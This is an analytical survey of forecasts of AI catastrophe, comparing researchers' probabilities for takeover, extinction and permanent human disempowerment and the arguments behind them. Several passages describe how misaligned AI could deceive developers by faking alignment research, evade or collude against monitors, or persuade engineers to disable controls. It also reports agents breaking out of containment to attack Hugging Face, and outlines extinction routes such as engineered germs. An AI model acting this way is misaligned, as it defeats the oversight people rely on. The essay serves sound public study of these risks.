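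Shlegeris's newer estimate is harder to compare with the older one. Spread evenly over ten years, the older 35% would be about 4% a year. But the newer 20% also covers major wars and the release of biological weapons connected with misalignment (quoted in full in Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*). Some of the increase therefore comes from asking about a broader event.

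News reports differ on whether Hubinger's estimate is conditional. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives odds of over 10% within a decade and adds that, according to Hubinger, Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, says the risk exists "without proper safeguards", which would make the estimate conditional and less alarming. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low.

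Amodei's phrase could cover a takeover, a pandemic designed with AI's help, or a permanent dictatorship. Greenblatt thought Amodei seemed to put the chance of takeover alone well below 40%.

Axios also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. MIRI quotes him as suggesting 10% within 20 years as a reasonable number for governments to use, but as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the "existential threat" was above 50%.

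### Scott Alexander's 20%

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives the most detailed explanation of a middle-range estimate. He defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs past this point would want to eliminate humans if companies did only as much safety work as normal business incentives encourage. He puts the chance at 20% with companies' current efforts.

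He then gives a 30% chance that, if those AIs don't eliminate humanity, something else permanently curtails its potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned or obey a regime with abhorrent values, or someone might start a nuclear war to stop a rival from winning the race. This adds 24 percentage points (0.80 × 0.30), bringing the total chance of an irreversibly bad outcome to 44%, close to Christiano's 46% in 2023. Alexander's P(doom), however, is 20%.

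Alexander doesn't assign all of the remaining 56% to eutopia. He gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it, but only a 20% chance that it also looks like utopia to people today. In worlds that seem utopian only to their inhabitants, people might be very happy with their entertainments but have given up important parts of human life.

### Reasons to expect things to go better

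One reason for this view is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. In 2023 Christiano thought that companies might solve enough of the problem simply because they wanted a good product, or because their staff cared a moderate amount. He wasn't convinced that some careless companies would be enough to cause a takeover, since armies and police forces would have powerful AIs too. He also didn't know whether a model that learned to answer easy questions honestly would answer hard ones honestly.

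Alexander finds today's language models surprisingly friendly. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others. Alexander thinks this suggests models have learned a general idea of what humans consider good and evil. If so, training an AI to be good in some respects might make it good in others that its developers never thought of. Developers will also train it to achieve things, which pushes it towards seeking power. It might end up like a workaholic who badly wants to succeed but wouldn't murder anyone to do it.

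AIs might also do the safety research themselves, as Kraus suggested in reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Alexander thinks the least intelligent AI that could solve alignment might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since millions of copies could work for what would feel to them like centuries. This approach depends on that AI arriving before any AI that could defeat humanity.

A misaligned AI might deliberately do this research badly. But to make the next generation of AIs share its aims, it would have to do the research properly, hide the results and give people convincing fakes. Alexander thinks developers would have a reasonable chance of catching it. They could monitor its internal workings for signs of deception, or offer some AIs a share of the future in return for exposing what others were hiding.

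A third hope is that people will get a warning and respond to it. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, an AI disaster or near-disaster scares people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of COVID-19 did. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to gain by waiting, so it might attempt a takeover that will probably fail. But people may not put AI in charge of anything dangerous until it seems reliable, and a superintelligence would be clever enough to wait.

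Smaller warnings have already occurred. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, pointed to incidents such as an attack by AI models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he thought these warnings should encourage AI companies to coordinate, but that the global race might still be hard to avoid. Axios reports that his resignation post drew over 110 million views, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano as saying that recent events are roughly what people might expect to see "shortly before something really bad would happen".

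Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger completely, his 20% risk estimate would fall to 12%. He leaves it at 20% because he expects pauses mainly in worlds that were likely to survive anyway, and because a pause may only postpone the disaster. His estimates with and without a possible pause are a few points on either side of 20%, and he rounds both to 20%. A long pause would also have its own dangers. Over 30 years, he gives a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself through biological weapons, and the same chance for nuclear weapons and for social decline.

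All of this depends on having time. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AIs match top human alignment researchers in the early 2030s, and the point of no return comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s. He mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's forecasts when he wrote this, and the group has since moved its prediction for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Someone who accepts the new date should expect fewer warnings and less time to act on them.

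### Would partial success be enough?

Pessimists answer that an AI could be friendly in most ways and still be disastrous. A 90% aligned AI doesn't necessarily give people 90% of a good future, because the remaining 10% of its aims might lead it to take over. Alexander partly accepts this, since he includes partly misaligned AIs among the things that could permanently curtail human potential, even if they don't want to eliminate humanity.

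The risk also depends on whether safety methods fail independently. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Suppose there are five approaches, each with a 40% chance of working, and people need only one to work. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, such as that people can tell when an AI is lying, the chance is only 40%.

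Alexander is hopeful because he thinks misaligned AIs would have to get past every defence, whereas Soares thinks humanity has to meet every requirement on a long list. Neither view is right in general, because people can tolerate some failures if their defences are independent and any one of them is enough, but not if every defence relies on the same AIs to work honestly.

People who hold this view also disagree about timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. But he gives a superhuman AI researcher less than a 50% chance of arriving that year, and thinks humanity is unlikely to pass the point of no return by the end of 2027. Someone can therefore be very pessimistic about an early superintelligence but only moderately worried about the next year.

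In 2023 a reader challenged Christiano's figures, estimating at least a 95% chance of disaster if efforts to prevent it were inadequate. Christiano's 50% was for a different condition, a world that made no effort. Such a world might still be safe if alignment turned out to be easy, but then its efforts could hardly be called inadequate. Christiano still saw a real disagreement. He had little sympathy for anyone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix, or confident that it wasn't. He said that someone confident that it was real and hard to fix might reasonably double Christiano's takeover probabilities, which would raise the 22% to 44%.

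### Numbers without a calculation

Sceptics object that these probabilities are not based on evidence. Gold (2026), a software engineer, makes this criticism of Hubinger's estimate in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations, compare previous outbreaks and rely on well-tested biology. By contrast, nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold thinks the public hears "10%" from a senior researcher and wrongly assumes that evidence supports it.

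The forecasters largely agree that their probabilities are subjective. In his September statement, Christiano says that his numbers express his own beliefs and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates. Gold accepts that such probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but objects to announcing them publicly.

If researchers warned only of "serious risks", one listener might think of a 1 in 1,000 chance and another of an even chance, which would justify very different policies. Axios compares Hubinger's estimate to an aircraft maker's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of planes has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe. Inside an AI company, people can use the same figure to express great uncertainty.

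Dividing an estimate into parts doesn't answer Gold's objection either. Christiano's breakdown lets readers check whether his beliefs are consistent and see which part they disagree with. But he had to guess each of the five parts, so the breakdown contains no more evidence than a single guess would.

Dellinger also suggests that some of these researchers work for non-profits that need donations, and that urgency helps raise money. Others saw Hubinger's statement as marketing for Anthropic shortly before its shares went on sale. Such motives are a reason to look for estimates from people with less to gain, but they don't show whether the true risk is above or below 10%.

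## The view that humanity will most likely survive without power

Vladimir Nesov expects AIs to let people live, probably in comfort, and to keep almost everything else for themselves. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues this on the assumption that AI companies continue on their current course and soon build AGI, which he defines as AI that can keep developing technology without essential help from people, up to and including superintelligence.

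### Cheap to keep alive, expensive to empower

The argument assumes that AIs will care about humanity at least a little. Companies train language models on human writing and then try to give them decent values, and even a mostly unsuccessful attempt might leave some concern for people. Nesov compares this to how people would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. If keeping the octopuses alive was completely safe and took almost no resources, most people wouldn't want them to die out. He accepts that his argument fails if AIs don't care even this much.

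A superintelligence would need very little of its resources to keep humanity alive. Once it was far enough ahead of people, they could not threaten it, and it would already have the best technology that physics allows. Its only lasting constraints would be the supply of matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. It could give people nearly the best lives possible with whatever matter it set aside for them.

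Nesov finds it reassuring that people would also be useless to the AI. Farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because they profit from them, and conquerors often mistreated people for similar reasons. An AI with nothing to gain from people has no such motive.

Galaxies are different, because even a superintelligence can't make more of them, and the AIs can't use any star that people own. Nesov therefore expects AIs to give people a good life but almost none of the universe. This arrangement would last indefinitely if the AIs could stop their own values from drifting. But a person who wanted to match the strongest AIs might need a whole star's worth of matter to think with. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out, having only a small share of what remains would also limit how long people could live.

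Nesov thinks the danger is greatest before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, while they and humanity could still fight. But the first AGIs might make this period safer. They would have their own alignment problem, since a superintelligence might not share their aims. He suggests that they might delay its development for decades while they worked on the problem. The superintelligence they eventually built would then be more likely to inherit their values, including some concern for people.

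One commenter on the post thought this unlikely and expected any real AGI to want faster progress. Many people would rather keep their current values than hand the future to someone wiser, but AIs might not. If the commenter is right, AIs' slight concern for people could disappear between the first AGIs and superintelligence, and extinction would be more likely than Nesov thinks.

### Nesov's numbers

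In early 2026 Nesov gave extinction a 15–30% chance and said that permanent disempowerment made up "maybe 90%" of the rest. That works out to roughly 63–77% for permanent disempowerment and 7–9% for eutopia, if everything left over counts as eutopia. He gave no deadline.

He had given similar estimates the year before:

| Date | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Eutopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, in comments on his post | 20% | 77% (implied) | 2% |
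| September 2025 | 10–30% | 60–85% (implied) | 5–10% (implied) |
| Early 2026 | 15–30% | 63–77% | 7–9% |

The first row omits a 1% chance of futures that change humanity into something people wouldn't have wanted. The September estimates allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence soon. Nesov puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment above 95% if someone builds it by 2050. He thinks the only straightforward and reliable way to avoid both is a lasting pause on building AGI.

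These numbers may overstate the chance that people alive today will survive. Nesov is forecasting whether humanity has a future, and he points out that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He would count that as humanity having a future, but under Greenblatt's definition it would be extinction, because everyone alive at the time would be dead.

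The 90% is also a personal judgement. AIs would give up less by sparing people than by also sharing the universe with them. This is a good reason to think that AIs that spare people would usually keep most of the universe, but it doesn't show whether they would do so 90% of the time or 60%.

### How people could lose power without a takeover

Nesov thinks the outcome he forecasts could also come about through gradual disempowerment, without AIs seizing power, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

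Kulveit and colleagues think institutions may keep serving people's interests more because they depend on people than because people can vote, strike and boycott. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

The economy is the simplest example. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and can pay for it because they have a job too. If AIs did all this work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

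Governments need people's taxes, labour and a good deal of voluntary obedience. A government that lives mainly on oil money needs less from its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A robot army could remove that limit. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He pointed out that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

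Culture has depended on people too. Duvenaud gives the extreme example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect whose rejection of violence and sex was bad for its own survival. Harmful ideas used to die out along with the communities that believed them. If AIs came to create ideas and pass them on to each other, an idea could keep spreading even if it was disastrous for people.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous basic income. This would prevent poverty, but people would depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Duvenaud expects many of them to become full-time activists, because lobbying for a bigger payment would be their only way to get richer. A government under constant pressure from millions of activists might restrict protest to stay in power, and it would no longer need people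 to move around freely and go to work.

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, meaning a world that had lost almost everything he values, whether or not everyone was literally dead. The estimate covers both sudden takeovers and gradual disempowerment, and he didn't give separate figures for each. In the future he considers most likely, people lose some of their power gradually, and then a coup or a misaligned AI takes the rest.

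Nesov's estimates for extinction and disempowerment add up to about 92%, but this total is hard to compare with Duvenaud's forecast. Nesov sets no deadline, and he counts comfortable lives without power as disempowerment, while Duvenaud might not call all of them doom.

### Why people might not stop it

People would presumably notice that they were losing power and try to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In their account, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and nothing counteracts this. People might organise against AI, and countries might adopt it at different speeds or reverse course. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict before it arrives.

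Kulveit doesn't believe that technology makes the outcome inevitable. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he attacks a blog post for "complete technological determinism" and argues that civilisation, though badly coordinated today, is becoming more able to act deliberately. The paper claims only that competition will make resistance difficult. Duvenaud expects voters to elect politicians who promise to protect jobs from AI, then find that competition with other countries prevents those politicians from keeping their promise.

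Jedlička's criticism is a good reason not to be confident in any single path, but it doesn't show that the outcome will be better. A conflict over AI could end with strong limits on its use, or with a government that uses AI to crush its opponents. Much depends on when the conflict happens, because workers have often won concessions by refusing to work, and that is effective only while someone needs their labor.

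If people had loyal AI advisers that could predict where a policy would lead, the AIs could warn them before they gave up too much power. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope but has two doubts. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with some wars, and governments might not allow people to have such AIs. A government that bans AIs from helping terrorists might also ban them from organising an effective protest, and keep the fully obedient ones for itself.

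He also thinks AI will eventually make it much easier for powerful groups to reach agreements and enforce them. An early agreement could guarantee people a permanent share of the world's resources. But people will be losing influence in the meantime, so they might no longer be included in the negotiations by the time such agreements become possible.

### Is the middle outcome too narrow?

A critic of Nesov's forecast called permanent disempowerment a "knife's edge" because the AIs would have to care about people enough not to kill them, but not enough to respect their wish for long lives or a larger share of the universe. On this view, AIs that care too little will cause extinction, AIs that care a bit more will produce something close to utopia, and very few will fall in between. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly called the balance "very fragile".

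The middle range, in which AIs care enough about people to let them survive but not enough to share power with them, seems very wide. With about four billion reachable galaxies and a hundred billion stars in each, there are roughly 4 × 10^20 stars, and 1% of them is 4 × 10^18. If AIs gave people resources in proportion to how much they cared about them, AIs that cared just enough to leave people the Sun could care a billion billion times more and still give them less than 1% of the stars.

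However, AIs may rarely fall within this wide range, because training might usually produce either an AI that fully shares human values or one that doesn't care about people at all. Nesov finds this implausible because he expects AIs to resemble "weird artificial humans", who care about people roughly as much as people care about each other. Most people don't want strangers to starve but wouldn't give one a tenth of their savings.

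Some of the disagreement is about what counts as utopia. The critic expects a good outcome partly because human welfare would take so few resources to provide. Nesov agrees that it would take few resources, but he doesn't consider welfare alone to be eutopia. The critic also wouldn't consider it a tragedy if humanity got only 10% of the galaxy, while Nesov doubts that AIs would give people even 1% of the future.

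People may also put too much probability on disempowerment, the middle outcome, because they want humanity to survive but can't believe that AIs would share the universe. One way to check for this is to imagine that disempowerment is impossible and divide all the probability between extinction and eutopia. If Nesov's estimates for those two stayed in proportion, extinction would have a 64–81% chance. So someone who accepts the knife-edge objection but otherwise agrees with Nesov should think extinction and eutopia are both much more likely than he does.

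### Where Greenblatt and Nesov disagree

Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at 40% and expects about a quarter of takeovers to lead to extinction, which leaves about a 30% chance of a takeover that people survive. Nesov's estimate of 63–77% for disempowerment is more than twice as high. Most of the difference comes from futures in which Greenblatt expects no takeover.

When they discussed this in early 2026, Nesov asked whether people in those futures would own a few racks of computers or galaxies. Greenblatt replied with an example of AIs gaining power through trade, which his definition of takeover excludes. In his example, companies build AIs that everyone knows have their own aims, so the companies have to pay them wages. The AIs form a cartel, keep their wages high and eventually own nearly everything. Greenblatt agrees that this could happen but thinks it is too unlikely to change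 his overall view.

Nesov would call it permanent disempowerment. He doesn't think it matters whether the AIs followed the rules, because AIs much more capable than people could get almost any result without breaking them. For example, they might persuade people to appoint AI successors or sign away their claims to other stars. His test is whether individual people end up with at least a star each, or the equivalent in computing power, for much longer than trillions of years.

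Nesov's test has a weakness too, because people who understood their options and freely chose a modest life on Earth would fail it. The definition in *Levels of Doom* handles this case better because it depends on whether people have the resources and freedom to grow if they want to.

They also disagree about what would happen. The main argument for Greenblatt's view is that powerful people like being powerful. Shareholders, directors and politicians would want to know whether a new arrangement would eventually leave them with nothing. If it would, they could reject it out of self-interest alone, without coordinating with anyone. Some people might use AI to take power from others, but humans would still hold power.

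Defenders of the gradual disempowerment paper reply that individuals have less control than this assumes, since even chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time doing what their institutions need. One defender imagines two groups, each with its own AIs. The first tells its AIs to make the group as powerful as possible, and the second does the same but insists that people stay in charge. In this scenario, the first group wins, but its people lose control of it.

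Slower growth matters even if the competition isn't winner-takes-all. Suppose the two groups start with equal wealth. The first doubles its wealth every year, while the second grows by 90% a year because people take time to approve decisions. The second group would have 37% of the groups' combined wealth after ten years and 7% after fifty.

But people in the first group might let AIs make all the decisions and still keep the profits. They would then be as powerful as the owner of a company with an excellent manager. Whether this could last depends on property rights. Duvenaud doubts that people would forever remain the legal owners of an economy they didn't understand or contribute to, especially if AIs won legal rights. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small share permanently. That supports Nesov's prediction that people survive, though people with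 only a small share would still be disempowered.

### Would a comfortable life without power be so bad?

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics of MIRI's book, thinks that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he points out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people now think this was bad. Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as he understands it, ended up slightly poorer.

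The comparison is limited because people who couldn't enhance their minds would have no way to join the AIs, whereas an aristocrat's grandchildren could become engineers or start a business and so join the class that had replaced the aristocracy. That is why Nesov cares so much about whether AIs would let people grow.

Nesov also thinks people judge disempowerment by the wrong timescale. Someone who expects to live for eighty years loses nothing noticeable if AIs own the other galaxies, but someone who could live for trillions of years and become superintelligent would lose almost everything they might have had. He thinks humanity could wait a thousand years before creating superintelligence and get far more of the universe by doing so.

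One objection to waiting is that everyone alive today would probably die first, whereas AI might soon be able to extend their lives. Nesov answers that people could have their bodies frozen when they die, in the hope that future technology will revive them. Since hardly anyone does this, he doubts that many people take the argument about saving current lives seriously. This reply is weak, because people may not expect freezing to work. One commenter doubted that the revived person would be the same person, or that anyone would keep the bodies frozen through a period of upheaval.

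Duvenaud argues for keeping control because people who stay in charge can still hand the future to AIs if they later decide they should, but probably can't take control back once they have lost it. When people tell him they don't care who runs the Earth in a thousand years, he asks them to imagine their children, grandchildren and later descendants, and say on which day it would be all right for someone to kill or replace them.

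Wiblin suggested that human control might be worse if AIs can suffer, because people might exploit them forever. In that case, someone who cares about all conscious beings might prefer that AIs took over. Duvenaud replied that competing AIs might create other AIs and treat them just as badly.

Duvenaud's forecast depends heavily on these values. He said his 70–80% estimate would fall to 5–10% if he thought a future full of intelligent, competing beings was good even without humans. The remaining risk would be that a single power permanently dominated the world and got its values mostly wrong.

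## The view that catastrophe is unlikely

Some people put the chance of catastrophe from AI at a few per cent, and others far below 1%. One of the lowest estimates comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. TechRadar reported in April 2024 that LeCun put the risk below 0.01% and thought an asteroid more likely to wipe us out. People usually quote this figure without a time frame or conditions. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The typical superforecaster in a 2022 tournament also put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%.

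Several separate arguments support estimates this low. Some make any takeover less likely, while others only make it less likely that everyone would die.

### Many things have to go wrong

In one version of the argument, there is a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves it badly misaligned, and a 30% chance that better methods then fail to fix the problem. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of badly misaligned superintelligence. People might also notice the danger in time, or the AI might try to take over and lose. If each of those possibilities halves the risk, it falls to 2%.

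The best reply is that the steps aren't independent. If a problem is hard enough that ordinary training fails, the better methods may well fail too. If the second 30% were 70%, the 8% would become 19% and the final figure would be almost 5%.

The bullseye framework, a 2023 argument, gives fuller reasons to expect some of the steps to fail. In this framework, humanity is safe if developers build an AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone before they build one that could conquer the planet.

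| | Can't conquer the world | Can conquer the world |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't want to | Flawed tool | Friendly superman |
| Wants to | Warning shot | Extinction or enslavement |

Pessimists often argue that most possible minds would have dangerous aims. But according to the framework, developers don't pick minds at random, and most possible minds, including those of the eight billion people alive today, couldn't conquer the world anyway.

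One reason to expect AIs to stay in the left-hand column is that every complex program has bugs. Testing removes the flaws that affect an AI's job but can leave others. Bobby Fischer's belief in wild conspiracy theories didn't harm his chess. Similarly, an AI that runs a business brilliantly might have equally strange ideas about war. A plan for conquest would also include steps that nobody can calculate in advance. An AI trying to build microscopic factories out of proteins would probably need a lot of trial and error, which would give people time to catch it.

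The framework also gives reasons to doubt that AIs will want to take over. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to take over the universe, but one that wants to make a reasonable number by the end of the week doesn't. Plotting a takeover uses computing power and helps the AI only if the takeover succeeds, so training may favour AIs that don't plot. Developers can also add deadlines, limited goals and rules against killing. These measures can work even if an AI considers rebelling, as long as they make rebellion too hard to carry out.

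Even very bad odds might then be survivable. Suppose one AI in a million is friendly, but only one in a billion can conquer the world. Almost any AI could then provide a warning by rebelling and failing. After some do, governments impose strict controls and researchers learn from the failures. One AI in a thousand is friendly in the next generation, and half are in the one after that. Defences improve as fast as the AIs' abilities, so still only one in a billion can conquer the world. The friendly AIs then help to guard against the rest.

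This story works only if the odds of conquest are low, and it assumes that they are. It also treats every AI as independent of the others, whereas a few companies run huge numbers of copies of a few models. If a new model can take over, every copy of it can, and there may have been very few failed rebellions beforehand.

The claim about blind spots has weakened most since 2023. Companies deliberately train AIs in many of the skills a takeover would need, such as planning, cybersecurity, research and running organisations. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark listed AI's recent achievements, including passing the bar exam in 2023, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and the discovery of new flaws in software. He emphasised that they all come from the same underlying technology (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). An AI with such broad abilities is much less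 like Fischer. But none of these achievements required experiments on the physical world, so they are weaker evidence against the claim that a takeover would need slow trial and error.

### Rivals and institutions could stop a rogue AI

An AI's chance of taking over depends on how capable everyone else is, including other AIs. Many takeover stories omit those other AIs and pit a single AI against humanity. If each rogue AI faces a thousand equally capable safe ones, making them all smarter doesn't help the rogue.

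The strongest AI systems might also be teams of specialised AIs rather than single general ones, just as a champion runner, cyclist and swimmer would easily beat the world's best triathlete in a relay. If so, each team would need only a modestly capable AI as its manager, and people could replace a manager that rebelled without losing much.

People have ways to control AIs that don't depend on giving them the right aims. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe many of these methods in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Operators can give an AI access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, install automatic cut-offs and have simpler, more reliable AIs monitor it. They can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker finds them.

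These defences are much weaker if they all fail together. Narayanan himself pointed out in a 2026 note on AI research that everyone uses the same or similar models, which makes their ideas more alike. If the monitoring AIs are copies of the AI they monitor, they may share its aims or overlook the same tricks. Several misaligned AIs could also agree to divide power among themselves, which would leave people no better off than if one AI took it all.

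In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AIs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face. The attack gave some evidence of how well companies apply such controls. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the closed environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable".

He may be right about the cause, but the argument depends on companies taking the precautions as well as knowing about them, and one of the leading companies had failed to take them. The incident is therefore better evidence against trusting companies to be careful than for hostile AI. It also worked somewhat like one of the framework's warning shots, because it helped set off the public alarm that September, according to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026).

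### Killing every human is physically hard

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to look for a way AI could kill everyone. They expected to find no conclusive scenario. They considered only whether an AI could do it, not whether it would want to. Vermeer described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in May 2025.

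The team judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease is more dangerous. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team thought a combination of engineered germs probably could come close to 100%, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off.

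Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things to succeed:

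- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- a way to keep going after the people who maintain its machines had died

He thinks this would be "very hard" but doesn't rule it out, and he accepts that someone could create such an AI unintentionally. The team expected to find no way to kill everyone, but found two that might work. Its results therefore give reason to doubt that extinction would be easy, but they don't support a figure as low as LeCun's.

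Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, makes a similar argument. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complains that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligence that wanted to wipe out humanity would do it. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would find a method that people can't foresee. Marcus reasonably wants more than that before accepting that extinction is nearly certain, but the lack of a detailed plan is weak evidence that no plan exists.

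The best reply is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, which surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its nine million people, or roughly 0.01%. (This excludes soldiers killed in the earlier fighting.) Once an AI had control, it could spend centuries hunting down isolated communities, or order some people to kill others. It could also pay people to do jobs that would otherwise need advanced robots.

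The physical difficulty of killing everyone is therefore no obstacle to permanent disempowerment, and it lowers the chance of extinction only if people would regain control before an AI killed everyone. The events of 2026 haven't changed what ash or germs can do, and are more relevant to whether an AI could gain control of physical systems. The Hugging Face attack showed that AIs can break into outside computers, but running a chemical industry in secret would be much harder.

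### New technology spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's benefits still hadn't shown up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt the plants around production lines and changed how people worked.

They think AI faces similar delays. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but this use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Delays are longest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took over twenty years to develop because engineers couldn't safely let them learn from crashes.

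If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to catch misaligned AI before it can do serious harm. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of an army. Narayanan and Kapoor see deceptive AI, which only pretends to behave well, as an engineering problem, and they expect other AIs to help detect it. They give no probability of catastrophe and describe their forecast as the median outcome.

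They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the matter. The distinction is useful, but a speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and 2% was the right figure to plan around until those measurements came in.

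In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a mid-2025 reply, the AI Futures Project argued that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. It also argued that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use their latest models as soon as they finish them, and those models could speed up AI research while the rest of the economy barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument barely applies to a takeover that begins with military AI.

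Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Narayanan reports that AI now writes essentially all the code at many software companies, a change that took about a year. But these companies still need people, their output has grown only moderately, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions, that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A 2026 reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, argues that both predictions have failed or soon will. Persuasion matters more for takeover, because an AI that could talk engineers into switching off its controls wouldn't have to defeat those controls itself. The reply also argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

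In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds an explicit condition to the theory, now defending it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AIs that repeatedly improve themselves. In mid-2025 the AI Futures Project expected AIs to begin doing this within two to ten years. Its November 2026 forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, near the early end of that range. Someone who gives such a discontinuity a 30% chance can apply the argument from slow adoption only to the other 70%, so that argument alone can't bring their overall estimate below 1%.

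Slow adoption also gives little protection against gradual disempowerment, which happens bit by bit anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will mostly keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their argument holds as long as human supervision prevents more losses than it causes. If AI becomes so reliable that supervisors mainly slow it down, the same market forces will push firms to remove them.

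### Earlier alarms came to nothing

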